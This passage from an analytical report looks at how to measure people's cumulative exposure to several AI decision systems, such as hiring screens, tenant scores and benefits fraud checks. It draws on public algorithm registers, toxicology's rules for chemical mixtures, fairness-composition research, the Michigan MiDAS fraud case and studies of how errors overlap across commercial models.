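| Hiring screen | Interview or rejection | 40 | Moderate each time, high if all fail | Yes, but many employers screen | One vendor behind 25 of the 40 |
| Tenant score | Offer or refusal of a flat | 5 | High | Only with landlords who do not use scores | One vendor behind 4 of the 5 |
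| Benefits fraud detection | Payments continue or stop | 12 | High | No | One system for the whole state |
| Car insurance pricing | Annual premium | 1 | Moderate | Can change insurer, cannot legally drive without one | Unknown |
| Benefit finder | Family learns of unclaimed help | 2 | Moderate, usually a gain | Yes | One charity |

A workable rule for the record is to count one contact each time a system's output could change a decision about the person. The monthly fraud check would then count even when it flags nothing. The rule fits continuous systems less well. Software that monitors a warehouse worker all day has no natural number of contacts, so an assessor might record the hours of monitoring and the number of disciplinary or pay decisions that draw on the data.

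The contacts in the table total 60 a year, but that figure means little because two thirds of them are job applications, most of which matter less individually than a single fraud flag that stops someone's money for food. Averages also hide large differences between people. Someone looking for work might send 200 applications in a year while someone settled in a job sends none, so an assessor should report how contacts are distributed across the group, including the figure for the most exposed tenth. Combining frequency, stakes and choice into one number requires weights, and how to set them is a separate problem.

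The table includes a vendor column because 25 rejections by one model may amount to one judgement repeated 25 times. Outsiders will find this column the hardest to fill in, so "unknown" should be an acceptable entry. Otherwise, readers could mistake a blank for evidence that the systems share no vendor.

### Public registers in 2026

A count can start with the lists that several governments publish of the algorithms they use. The Dutch register held 1,450 descriptions on 5 June 2026, up from 1,034 the previous July, according to the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026). Public bodies had classed 41 of them as high-risk AI systems and another 653 as "impactful algorithms". By then 513 organisations had joined, but some, such as Maastricht, had not published any entries. Amsterdam had 69 entries and Rotterdam 28, and Gouda had not joined. Only two of the 25 regional health services had published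 anything. When an organisation has no entries, a reader cannot tell whether it uses no algorithms or has not described them.

The best check on the register's completeness is from 2024, when the Algemene Rekenkamer, the Netherlands Court of Audit, asked 70 central government organisations which AI systems they used. They reported 433 systems, past or present, of which only 5% were in the register, according to DataGuidance's *Netherlands*. The 5% figure somewhat overstates the failure, since 167 of the systems were experimental and not all systems have to be registered. It is also out of date, because the register has grown a great deal. Without a new count of systems in use, nobody can say what share of them the 1,450 descriptions cover. The responsible minister told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, in the 2024–25 session that government auditors would test the entries for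 quality and completeness.

Organisations rated 30 of their systems as high-risk, but the Algemene Rekenkamer also found that the risk labels may be unreliable, because organisations had an incentive to rate systems lower to avoid the strict requirements of the EU's AI Act. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, says smaller public bodies lag behind in managing AI because they have less capacity. This matters for exposure because a small municipality's benefits system is as important to its residents as Amsterdam's is to people there.

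The UK register is much smaller, with 125 records in 2026, according to *Designing transparency for government AI*. By the end of 2025, the government had published, as promised, a record of every tool within the rules that it had identified in its departments as of March that year. The promise did not cover the public bodies attached to those departments. According to the *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard Hub*, some of those bodies must also publish records if they serve the public directly, but the standard is only a recommendation for the wider public sector. In February 2026 a minister, Ian Murray, told Parliament that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in operation across government. According to his answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), the government enforces the standard by requiring teams that ask for money for a tool within the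 rules to commit to publishing a record before they receive the funds. This gives the government little leverage over tools it has already paid for.

US federal agencies list far more AI uses. Their 2025 inventory contains 3,611, of which agencies had deployed or piloted 1,818, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). It omits the Department of Defense and parts of the intelligence community. Agencies write their own entries, and Brookings found that some offices are unsure what to report. NASA went from 18 uses to 425 in a year, and its spokeswoman told FedScoop that the jump came from changes in reporting, not a major change in use. The overall growth rate is also uncertain. Brookings puts it at 69%, while Global Government Forum, using a lower 2024 total, puts it at 105%.

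Agencies classed 445 of the 2025 uses as high-impact, so they must explain how they test and monitor these uses and how people can appeal. Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lacked some of the required information. Agencies first presumed that another 110 uses were high-impact but then decided they were not, often because AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. An assessor should therefore review the whole inventory, not just the uses labelled high-impact.

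The EU database of high-risk AI systems is not yet open. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 71*, the European Commission must set up this public database, which must also list systems in the same fields that their providers have judged not to be high-risk. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reports that the Commission has postponed it until the second half of 2027. Most of the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and benefits now apply from 2 December 2027, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). A separate article of the Act on the duty to register kept its original date of August 2026, so companies may already have to register even though the database is not open.

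When it opens, the database should be the first of these registers to include private hiring and insurance products, but it will still leave a large gap in any count of exposures. Among the organisations that use high-risk systems, the law's preamble calls for public authorities to register (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A hiring product used by 500 private employers could therefore appear as a single entry from its vendor, without a list of those employers.

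Germany has no national algorithm register. Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato (2026), in *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?*, found at least five state and federal initiatives there, with different scopes and aims. They turned an existing proposal for a national register into checklists, used them to audit the German platforms, and concluded that the platforms need several changes to be useful for transparency. The checklists are public, and an assessor could use them to see which fields a register lacks before relying on it.

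In *Dutch Comfort*, an early criticism of AI registers, Cath and Jansen (2021) pointed out that Helsinki's register had five entries, mainly for chatbots, and that both Helsinki's and Amsterdam's registers left out some of the most harmful uses of AI, in welfare and law enforcement. The criticism about omissions applies less to the US inventory, where law enforcement accounts for 170 of the Justice Department's entries. But Cath and Jansen also objected that registers detach algorithms from their social and political context, and adding entries does not fix that. A good description of a fraud model may explain its purpose and data without mentioning how many people lost payments, how long they waited for an appeal or what they lived on meanwhile.

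Registers would help little with the hypothetical tenants above. Four of the five systems belong to private companies or a charity. The fifth, the fraud check, belongs to a state agency, so the federal inventory would not list it either. Registers mainly help with the first two fields of the record, and only for public bodies.

### Other sources of exposure data

Procurement records can fill some of the gaps, particularly on shared vendors. A contract names the supplier, and a search across cities or states can show which ones bought the same product. According to *AI in Action*, an earlier US federal inventory linked AI uses to specific contracts and solicitations. Most entries in the 2025 inventory give no information on who developed the system. Brookings found that contractors helped develop 72% of the fully operational systems for which the inventory includes this information.

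Contracts show that a system was bought, but not whether it is used. A city may buy a product and never switch it on, or receive an AI feature in an update to software it bought years earlier. There is no purchase contract for systems that agencies build themselves, and private employers and landlords do not publish their contracts. Gilman notes that many agencies buy algorithmic software under non-disclosure agreements, although US courts have sometimes put people's right to fair procedure above trade secrecy in cases about Medicaid care and teacher ratings.

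Surveys can collect information that registers and contracts lack, including how many jobs and flats people applied for, what they stood to lose and whether they had any alternative. They are much worse at detecting AI. Every US state uses automated systems to determine eligibility for benefits. Yet in an informal national survey of legal aid staff that Gilman describes, nobody thought that benefits applications involved automated systems "very frequently", and 45% did not know whether their clients faced automated decisions. Clients are unlikely to know about these systems if specialist lawyers do not.

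It would be better to ask people only about their contacts with organisations, and to ask the organisations about their software. If members of a group each report 40 job applications a year, and a survey of employers finds that 60% screen with AI, the estimate would be 24 AI screenings per person per year. This assumes that 60% of the group's applications go to employers that screen with AI. The estimate could be far too low if those employers are concentrated in the kind of work the group does. Asking people which companies they applied to would help correct it.

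Volunteers can provide more direct evidence by joining a browser panel, where they install software that records the adverts, prices and rankings that websites show them. Researchers can compare, for example, the housing adverts shown to different groups. But the software captures only what appears on the screen, so it cannot record the score behind a refusal. It also works poorly with phone apps, and the people who agree to install it are unlikely to be typical of a low-income population.

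People can also donate documents they already have, such as refusal letters and tenant-screening reports, or data that a company has released to them on request. These can identify a vendor and show what information it held. However, people must know about a file before they can ask for it. Gilman notes that a landlord may reject an applicant because of an algorithmic screening report without the applicant ever learning the reason. Donated documents will therefore overrepresent people who have an adviser or the time to pursue a complaint.

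Governments can get a more complete picture by linking their own records of each person's benefits, wages and court cases. Linked records include people who would never join a panel and do not depend on memory. But a benefits file may show that payments stopped without showing that software flagged the case, and private decisions mostly leave no trace in public data. An eviction appears because it goes through a court, whereas 40 rejected job applications appear only as a period without wages. The vendor data that Bommasani and colleagues used to follow applicants between employers do record such rejections, but access requires the vendor's consent.

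No single source fills all six fields, so an assessor would have to combine several. The assessor could sensibly start with registers and contracts to find the systems, then use a survey to estimate contacts and alternatives, and then check those estimates for part of the population against linked records or vendor data. Where sources give different figures for a system, the record should show the range.

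### The estimate of 92 million people

The most ambitious attempt to measure exposure so far came in November 2024 from TechTonic Justice, the advocacy group that De Liban founded. It estimated that AI decides some basic aspect of the lives of essentially all 92 million low-income people in the United States, defined as those with a household income below twice the federal poverty line. The 92 million figure is the size of the whole low-income population.

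TechTonic Justice defines AI broadly. It treats current products as a continuation of decades of automation and is concerned with AI "of any level of technical sophistication". Under this definition, a program that applies a fixed income limit can count as AI, as can a machine-learning model. Gilman's example of a simple algorithm is a food stamp calculator that does exactly what its programmer specified.

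There is a good argument for including such programs. Programmers sometimes mistranslate the rules into code, and Gilman says that millions of Americans have lost benefits through coding errors. Losing food assistance is just as harmful when the software is simple. The argument against including them is that a calculator working correctly gives the same answer as a clerk working by hand, so the rule causes the hardship and removing the software would change nothing. The broad definition suits an inventory of places where software could do harm, but it makes "decided by AI" a misleading description of many of the cases.

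The group built up its picture from separate counts for each area of life. These are the largest, in millions of people.

| Area | People reached, by TechTonic Justice's count |
|---|---|
| Medicaid | 73 |
| Food assistance | 42 |
| Housing, through landlords' background screening | 39.8 |
| Work, including gig workers | at least 32.4 |
| Private health insurance | 30.6 |
| Medicare Advantage, private plans within the public insurance program mainly for older people | 16.5 |
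| Schools | 13.25 |
| Social Security disability benefits | 10.6 |

Most of these figures look like counts of people enrolled in a program or living under an arrangement where AI has some role. The Medicaid figure, for example, covers people who may encounter AI when they enrol, when an agency assesses their need for home care, or when a private insurer decides whether to authorise treatment. One person might encounter it at all three points every year and another only at enrolment, yet each adds one to the total. The figure for disability benefits includes "current or planned uses", so some of the contacts had not happened yet.

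These choices make the individual figures generous but affect the headline claim less. If every state automates benefits eligibility and most low-income people deal with a benefits program, almost all of them will have some contact with an automated system. "Essentially all" is therefore plausible on the group's definition. A narrower definition that excluded rule-based software would give a lower number, though the published counts do not show how much lower.

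An exact count of the people reached would still not show how many were harmed. TechTonic Justice accepts that the decisions "may not be universally negative". It lists resulting harms in each area, such as lost benefits or refused housing, but does not estimate how many of the people reached suffer them. Its strongest evidence of harm comes from particular cases. Officials using AI cut the home care of 4,000 disabled people in Arkansas and falsely accused 40,000 people in Michigan of unemployment insurance fraud. A third example, of 4 million people in Texas facing the potential loss of health insurance, is again a count of people reached.

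Reach is still worth knowing because it sets an upper limit on how many people one fault can affect. De Liban argues that a biased caseworker or landlord can affect at most a few hundred people, whereas an error in a central system can affect millions. Gilman's examples of coding errors support this. An assessor choosing where to look first has a strong reason to consider a system that handles 73 million people, even before anyone has shown that it does harm.

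A cumulative assessment requires data on how the areas overlap, which the estimate lacks. The counts for low-income people and low-wage workers across all the areas, including smaller ones such as child welfare, add up to about 266 million, or nearly three areas per person. The three health insurance counts alone total 120 million, more than the entire low-income population of 92 million, so some people must appear twice or fall outside that population. Taken at face value, the 266 million could mean that nearly everyone meets AI in about three areas of life, or equally that 30 million people meet it in five or six areas and the other 62 million in only one or two. The cumulative burden would be far more concentrated in the second case. Surveying the same households about every area could distinguish the two cases without waiting for any of the registers to be complete.

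## In what ways do the effects of several AI systems combine?

The effects of several AI systems could add up, fall repeatedly on the same few people, make one another worse or partly cancel out. A household that deals with AI in five areas of life may therefore not be five times as badly off as one that deals with it in one. Toxicologists have faced this problem with chemicals for about a century. They would prefer to test the mixture that people drink or breathe, but such data are extremely rare, according to the EPA's *Framework for Estimating Noncancer Health Risks Associated with Mixtures* (2024). So they predict a mixture's effect from what each chemical does alone, using a few standard rules. An assessor with separate test reports on several AI systems needs similar rules.

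### When doses add up

Dose addition treats the chemicals in a mixture as dilutions of one another that differ only in strength. Its most common form is the hazard index. The assessor divides each exposure by the safe limit for that chemical and adds the results:

Hazard index = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

Here E is an exposure and L is its limit. A total of 1 or less counts as no significant concern, while a higher total is a reason to investigate or reduce the exposures (Hertzberg, Teuschler and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of the Interaction-Based Hazard Index Formula Using Data on Four Trihalomethanes*).

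The EPA has applied the index to PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals. It set a level of 10 nanograms per litre of drinking water for each of three PFAS: PFHxS, PFNA and HFPO-DA. Water with 4 nanograms per litre of PFHxS, 5 of PFNA and 3 of HFPO-DA is below all three levels, but its hazard index is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2. In 2024 the EPA made an index of 1 the enforceable limit for mixtures of these chemicals and a fourth, PFBS. In May 2026 it proposed to withdraw that limit, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*.

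The same sum works for burdens that draw on one limited resource. Suppose a tenant has $100 left each month after paying for rent and food. An insurer's pricing model adds $40 to the premium, a benefits system deducts $50 to recover a supposed overpayment, and a scheduling program cuts a shift worth $30. The tenant could absorb any two of these losses, but all three come to 1.2 times the spare money, leaving the tenant $20 short on rent. Because the spare money serves as the safe limit, the index also reflects vulnerability. For a family with $300 to spare, the same three losses give an index of only 0.4.

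Hertzberg and colleagues describe the index as an aid to decisions. It does not estimate how many people will fall ill, so an index of 2 does not mean twice as much illness as an index of 1. The index also requires a safe limit for every exposure. Toxicologists can derive these limits from studies of people and animals, but there is no agreed safe number of fraud checks or tenant scores.

Relative potency factors convert every chemical into an equivalent dose of one well-studied chemical:

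Equivalent dose = r₁x₁ + r₂x₂ + … + rₙxₙ

Here x is the dose of a chemical and r is its strength relative to the well-studied one. ATSDR's *Background Information on the Assessment of Additivity and Interactions*, from the US Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, gives an example in which chemical A is three times as potent as chemical B. One unit of A plus three units of B should then have the same effect as two units of A. The EPA has used potency factors for two groups of pesticides and a stricter version for dioxins, according to *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?*

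Potency factors predict the size of an effect, but they require more evidence than the hazard index. The chemicals must cause the same kind of damage, and their effects must grow with the dose in a similar way. Someone assessing AI systems could convert burdens into days of lost income, for instance counting a stopped benefit payment as ten days and a cancelled shift as one. This would work for financial losses, but not for an eviction or a humiliating interview.

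### When separate risks combine

Under the rule of independent action, also called response addition, each chemical causes harm in its own way and may affect different people. The assessor multiplies together the chances of escaping each harm and subtracts the result from 1:

Share of people harmed = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

ATSDR works through a case in which one chemical affects 8% of people and another affects 17%. If sensitivity to one is unrelated to sensitivity to the other, the mixture affects 1 − (0.92 × 0.83), or 23.6%. If the people most sensitive to one are also the most sensitive to the other, the 17% already includes the 8%, so the total is 17%. If the people most sensitive to one are the least sensitive to the other, nobody belongs to both groups and the total is 25%. *Guidance on harmonised methodologies for human health, animal health and ecological risk* (More, Bampidis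 and colleagues, 2019), written for the European Food Safety Authority, calls "response addition" a misnomer because the assessor multiplies the shares of people each chemical leaves unaffected.

Toxicologists usually apply dose addition to chemicals that damage the same organ or act in the same way, and independent action to chemicals that act differently. Independent action is the usual default for cancer risks at low exposures. The choice matters most when every exposure is just below its limit. ATSDR's *Options and Issues for Assessing Health Impacts of Exposures to Multiple Chemicals* considers two chemicals, each at 90% of its limit. Independent action predicts no harm, because neither chemical is harmful alone, but dose addition gives a hazard index of 1.8 (0.9 + 0.9).

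Experiments give some support to the more cautious rule. More and colleagues cite tests in which mixtures of 14 and 19 pollutants harmed algae, water fleas, and the embryos of fish and frogs, even though each pollutant was at the concentration that environmental standards allow. This is a well-documented case of small burdens adding up, although not in humans. The tenant's three deductions follow the same pattern. None alone causes a missed rent payment, so independent action would wrongly predict that the tenant pays in full.

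An AI assessor could use dose addition for burdens that use up the same money or time. Independent action suits yes-or-no events, such as wrongful denials by separate organisations, as long as the errors are independent.

### Synergy and antagonism

Toxicologists call it synergy when a mixture does more harm than the chosen rule predicts, and antagonism when it does less, so the same result can get different labels under different rules. If ATSDR's two chemicals made 24% of people ill, the result would roughly match the prediction for independent action but exceed the prediction for complete overlap by seven percentage points. Anyone who claims that two AI systems worsen each other's effects should therefore state what joint effect they expected. The simplest expectation is the additive null, which is the sum of the systems' separate effects.

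Strong synergy seems to be uncommon among chemicals. In a 1969 study described by ATSDR, dose addition predicted the toxicity of 350 pairs of industrial chemicals to within about a factor of five. A review cited by More and colleagues found synergy in 7% of pesticide pairs, 3% of metal pairs and 26% of pairs of antifouling agents, which keep ships' hulls clean. Such results make additive rules a reasonable default in toxicology.

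Studies of chemical mixtures are little help in estimating how often AI systems interact, because most chemicals come into contact by accident, whereas organisations deliberately exchange records about people. A benefits agency's finding can reach a lender or employer through a database built to share such information.

### Three wrongful denials

Suppose 1,000 people are each assessed by a landlord's system that wrongly denies 10% of them, an insurer's system that wrongly denies 10% and a benefits agency's system that wrongly denies 20%. At these invented rates, there would be 400 wrongful denials in total. As in the example of the three hiring firms, they could be concentrated on fewer people or spread across more.

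| Wrongful denials per person | People, if errors never overlap | People, if errors are independent | People, if errors overlap as far as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 648 | 800 |
| One | 400 | 306 | 100 |
| Two | 0 | 44 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 2 | 100 |
| Total denials | 400 | 400 | 400 |

If the errors are independent, 35.2% of people suffer at least one denial (1 − 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8) and 0.2% suffer all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2). If the errors overlap as much as possible, the landlord and the insurer deny the same 100 people, and the benefits agency denies those 100 and 100 others. Only 20% of people then suffer any denial, but 10% suffer all three, fifty times as many as under independence.

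The average is 0.4 denials per person in every case. An assessor who counted people with at least one denial would rate the greatest overlap best, while one who counted people with three denials would rate it worst. The ranking depends on whether a third denial does more harm than a first. If a first denial counts as 1 unit of harm, a second as 2 and a third as 3, total harm is 400 with no overlap, 450 if denials are independent and 700 with the greatest overlap. If the second counts as only 0.5 and the third as 0.25, the totals are 400, about 376 and 275, which reverses the order.

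Rising weights make sense when each denial uses up savings or closes off an alternative. Falling weights suit a loss that can happen only once, since a family that has lost its home to one mistake cannot lose it again to the next. Choosing the weights requires evidence about people's lives, and finding out which column is closest to reality requires records of the same people across several systems.

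### Fair systems can be unfair together

The hiring example also showed that overlap can differ between groups even when every system treats the groups alike. *Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) proved that classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as "accept" and "reject", can be fair individually but unfair in combination.

In their small example, everyone in group B has medium qualifications, while group A is half strong and half weak. A classifier accepts every strong applicant, 75% of medium ones and 50% of weak ones, so it accepts 75% of each group. If everyone applies twice and needs only one acceptance, 93.75% of group B succeed (1 − 0.25²). In group A, all the strong applicants and 75% of the weak ones succeed, or 87.5% of the group. Members of group A are therefore twice as likely to be rejected both times, although an audit of either application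 alone would find equal acceptance rates.

The advantage switches to group A if people need both decisions to be favorable, as when a student needs a college place and financial aid to attend. At the same acceptance rates, 62.5% of group A would get both, compared with 56.25% of group B. An assessor has to know how people use the decisions before comparing groups.

Dwork and Ilvento treat the gap in their example as partly a technicality, because applying twice brings every individual's chances closer together. Their main concern is individual fairness, which requires that people who are similarly suited to something have similar chances of getting it. Repeated decisions can violate this too. If two people have acceptance chances of 10% and 20%, three independent applications raise their chances of at least one success to 27.1% and 48.8%, which widens the gap from 10 points to almost 22.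 The gap shrinks to less than one point for people who start at 80% and 90%, so the widening affects people whose chances are low to begin with.

Systems can also compete for the same person's attention. In a hypothetical example, an employer's advertising program has an 80% chance of bidding to show a job advert to each of two equally qualified women. A household-goods company bids 60% of the time for one of them, a new mother, and 10% of the time for the other, because new mothers buy more of its products. If the household-goods company always wins when both bid, the new mother has a 32% chance (0.4 × 0.8) of seeing the job advert, and the other woman has a 72% chance (0.9 × 0.8). Dwork and Ilvento cite field research in which adverts meant to be gender-neutral reached men and women unevenly because advertisers competed more for some groups.

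An attempt to fix the problem may hide it. If the employer notices that too few women see the advert, it can bid more for women in general. It then reaches more women without young children, but the household-goods company still outbids it for new mothers. An audit by gender could show equal treatment, and the employer may not be allowed to collect the data on parenthood that would reveal the gap.

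Dwork and Ilvento propose that the platform first pick at random which advertiser may compete for a person, then run that advertiser's fair classifier. This preserves fairness, but the platform shows fewer adverts, and the method depends on a single platform controlling the slot. Landlords, employers and benefits agencies have no such coordinator. Dwork and Ilvento's proof shows only that unfair combinations exist for almost any two tasks, so measuring how common they are requires data from real systems.

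### Repetition without accumulation

*Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), a research agenda for conversational AI, argues that chatbots' small nudges, such as presenting facts selectively, "can compound to a significant degree of influence". However, many small effects do not necessarily add up to a large one.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a version of this idea on 3,160 people. They randomly gave some participants a chatbot that, for eight weeks, covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. A second group used an ordinary chatbot for the same eight weeks, and a third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The covert persuasion moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single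 open conversation.

The covert chatbot could argue only when the subject came up, so some participants may have heard few arguments. The experiment also tested only one chatbot and one policy, and several systems arguing for the same position might have a larger effect. But an assessor could no longer assume that eight weeks of exposure has a greater effect than one conversation.

Repeated effects may also not accumulate because they fade. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 points immediately after a conversation to 1.9 points at a later follow-up with the same people, so about 14% remained. If people kept having such conversations, spaced as far apart as the first conversation and the follow-up, and each had the same immediate effect, the total would level off at 12.9 ÷ (1 − 0.14), or about 15 points.

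An unpaid penalty grows with interest, and a false fraud finding can stay on file for years. To decide whether repeated exposures add up, an assessor therefore needs to know how long each effect lasts as well as how often the exposure occurs.

### Errors with a common source

A hiring-software vendor such as pymetrics can repeat one mistake at the many employers it serves. Using different vendors doesn't remove the problem if their models were trained on the same historical data.

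*How Algorithmic Systems Automate Inequality* (O'Sullivan, 2026), an opinion essay, gives the example of welfare agencies that train fraud models on past enforcement. Officials investigated poor and minority families more often, so those families appear more often in the data, and a model can wrongly rate them as higher risk. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is consistent with this argument. *Code and Consequences* (Gilman, 2026), a study of fraud detection in welfare, reports that the Dutch tax authority's algorithm associated fraud with low income and minority ethnicity. As many as 30,000 parents faced accusations and demands for repayment.

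The Dutch case shows one system's errors across many families. One can reasonably infer that a second agency using the same enforcement records would wrongly flag many of the same people. Gilman also mentions two algorithms in India. One wrongly recorded slum dwellers as car owners, so thousands of people lost their subsidised food, while the other recorded living people as dead and stopped their pensions. Some households may have lost both subsidised food and a pension.

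### From a false accusation to bankruptcy

One system's output can also become another decision-maker's input. Gilman describes an example in Michigan, where the unemployment insurance agency introduced a $47 million computer system, MiDAS, in 2013. The agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all its fraud investigators. Between October 2013 and August 2015, it accused more than 40,000 people of fraud.

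MiDAS spread a claimant's quarterly earnings evenly over the weeks of the quarter. Someone who earned $6,500 in the first half of a quarter and then lost their job would appear to have earned $500 in each of its 13 weeks, including weeks for which they had truthfully reported no earnings. The system posted questions to the claimant's online account and allowed ten days for an answer. It searched six years of records, so many of the people it questioned had long since stopped checking their accounts, and the agency sent no letter or email to alert them. If they did not reply, MiDAS automatically recorded fraud.

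Payments to current claimants then stopped, and the agency demanded up to four times the original benefits, plus interest. Some details of this process come from the plaintiffs' complaint in a federal lawsuit, as repeated by an appeals court. The evidence for the later consequences is more mixed.

| Step | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| False accusation | The state's auditor reviewed over 22,000 findings and judged 93% of them wrong | The error rate among findings outside the review |
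| Lost income | The state seized tax refunds and part of people's wages | How much each household lost |
| Bankruptcy | News reports counted bankruptcies among the accused | How many people would have gone bankrupt anyway |
| Lost homes | News reports described foreclosures and damaged credit | How many homes people lost because of an accusation |
| Lost jobs | People said that fraud findings appeared in their background checks | How many employers turned them down for that reason |

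Gilman puts the number of bankruptcies at "more than a thousand" in one passage and "over 11,000" in another, or about 2.5% and 28% of the 40,000 people accused. An exact count would still not show how many bankruptcies MiDAS caused, because everyone accused had claimed unemployment benefits, and losing a job can itself lead to bankruptcy. To isolate the effect of MiDAS, researchers would need to compare the accused with similar claimants whom it did not flag.

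Each link is still plausible. Seized wages leave less money for creditors, and employers who order background checks presumably read them. The number of other AI systems in the chain is less clear. Lenders commonly use algorithmic credit scores, but the rejections by employers could have come from software or from recruiters. Either way, rejections based on the same false fraud finding were not independent.

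### Running out of time and money to appeal

An appeal can stop a wrong decision from doing lasting damage, but it takes time and money that other problems may already have used up. In Michigan, claimants had thirty days to appeal. According to the court, most learned of the finding only after the deadline, and the agency left more than 90% of calls to its helpline unanswered. Dutch parents had to prove their innocence without knowing why officials suspected them or which documents were missing, and then faced long delays.

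These cases document how hard it was to challenge one agency. The interaction between systems is an inference from them, but a calculation shows how large it could be. Suppose an appeal reverses a wrongful denial 80% of the time, and a person has time for one appeal a month. One wrongful denial then leaves an average of 0.2 lasting denials, and two in different months leave 0.4, which matches the additive null. If both arrive in the same month and the person misses the deadline for the second, the average is 0.2 + 1, or 1.2. The joint harm is three times the sum of the separate harms, even though neither system's error rate has changed.

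Seizing money before an appeal makes this worse because it leaves the person less to spend on a lawyer, childcare during the hearing or travel to it. Gilman notes that poor people accused of benefits fraud in the United States have no right to a free lawyer in administrative proceedings, even though prosecutors can use the outcome in a criminal case. Losing one dispute can therefore weaken a person's position in the next.

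An assessor could look for this interaction by recording decision dates and appeal deadlines as well as the number of denials. Two people with three denials each may need very different help if one had a year to deal with them and the other had three weeks.

### When one effect offsets another

Some AI systems do less harm together than they would separately. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. The researchers told a chatbot to argue either for or against the theory. The chatbot could substantially raise or lower belief, but later corrections reversed the increases.

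In the experiments, the corrections reached the people the chatbot had misled. In other settings, corrections might not reach the people who were misled, just as a new park may not serve the people who breathe an incinerator's smoke.

Timing matters too. A program that finds unclaimed benefits may bring in $200 a month, which more than covers the tenant's $120 in losses. But if the money starts in June and the landlord files for eviction in April, the household loses its home even though its annual income is higher.

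## How often do all the systems fail the same person?

Two sets of AI systems with identical error rates can leave very different numbers of people with nothing, as the examples of the ten candidates and the three denials showed. Researchers have measured how errors overlap in practice for commercial recognition software, job applications and language models. Much of their work uses a method from Toups and colleagues (2023), which compares how often every system fails the same person with how often that would happen if the systems' errors were unrelated.

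### A matrix worked by hand

The method starts from the failure matrix, where a 1 marks a failure. In this invented matrix, three systems judge the same ten people.

| Person | System A | System B | System C | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
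| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

System A fails three people, B four and C five, so their error rates are 30%, 40% and 50%. The observed rate of systemic failure is the share of rows that contain only 1s. Persons 1 and 2 have such rows, so the rate is 20%.

The independence baseline is the rate at which all three systems would fail the same person if each kept its own error rate but erred independently of the others. It is the product of the error rates, 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.06, or 6%. The observed rate is more than three times as high.

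The same arithmetic gives the expected share of people with any other number of failures. For exactly one failure, the system that fails the person is A alone (0.3 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.09), B alone (0.7 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.14) or C alone (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21), which makes 44% in total. Statisticians call the full set of shares a Poisson-binomial distribution, which also describes the number of heads from several coins with different biases.

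| Failures | Expected if errors are independent | Observed in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21% | 30% |
| 1 | 44% | 40% |
| 2 | 29% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 20% |

The average is 1.2 failures per person in both columns. In the matrix, though, more people than expected have no failures or three, and fewer have one or two. Toups and colleagues call this pattern homogeneous outcomes.

With only ten people, the gap could easily be luck, so real studies need far more people. If everyone had a 6% chance of a full row of 1s, two or more people in ten would have one about 12% of the time.

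Job applicants do not all apply to the same places, so Bommasani and colleagues adapted the baseline. They multiply the rejection rates of the positions each applicant chose, then average the results over all applicants. Suppose one applicant chose two positions that reject 30% and 50% of people, and another chose two that each reject 60%. Their chances of two rejections are 15% and 36%, so the baseline for the pair is 25.5%.

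### Commercial systems on eleven datasets

Toups and colleagues first applied the method to predictions that another team had collected from products sold by Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Baidu and Face++ between 2020 and 2022. The products recognised emotions in photographs of faces, recognised spoken commands, or judged whether a text was positive or negative. Three products made predictions on each of the eleven datasets, and in every dataset all three got the same case wrong more often than the baseline predicts. The table shows four of the datasets, with baselines calculated from the products' published error rates.

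| Dataset | Error rates of the three products | Baseline | Observed | Observed ÷ baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFDB (faces) | 28.3%, 34.3%, 38.8% | 3.8% | 15.2% | 4 |
| DIGIT (speech) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% | 5 |
| WAIMAI (text) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% | 22 |
| AMNIST (speech) | 1.5%, 1.5%, 4.3% | 0.001% | 0.2% | about 200 |

Every product failed on the same 60 or so of the 30,000 AMNIST recordings, when independent errors would have produced fewer than one such recording. Dividing the observed rate by the baseline makes AMNIST look the worst of the four, but subtracting the baseline makes it look the best. A high ratio is good evidence that the errors have a common cause, but the problem can still affect very few people.

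The researchers also examined who benefits when a product improves. They took every case in which a product's accuracy rose by at least half a percentage point in a year and looked at the items it had initially got wrong. On average, the other two products had also failed on 27% of those items, but only about 10% of the product's new successes came from that group. Amazon's text product corrected 78 of these shared failures on the WAIMAI dataset between 2020 and 2021, but it also began to fail on 78 other items that the other two products already got wrong, so the total number of shared failures did not change.

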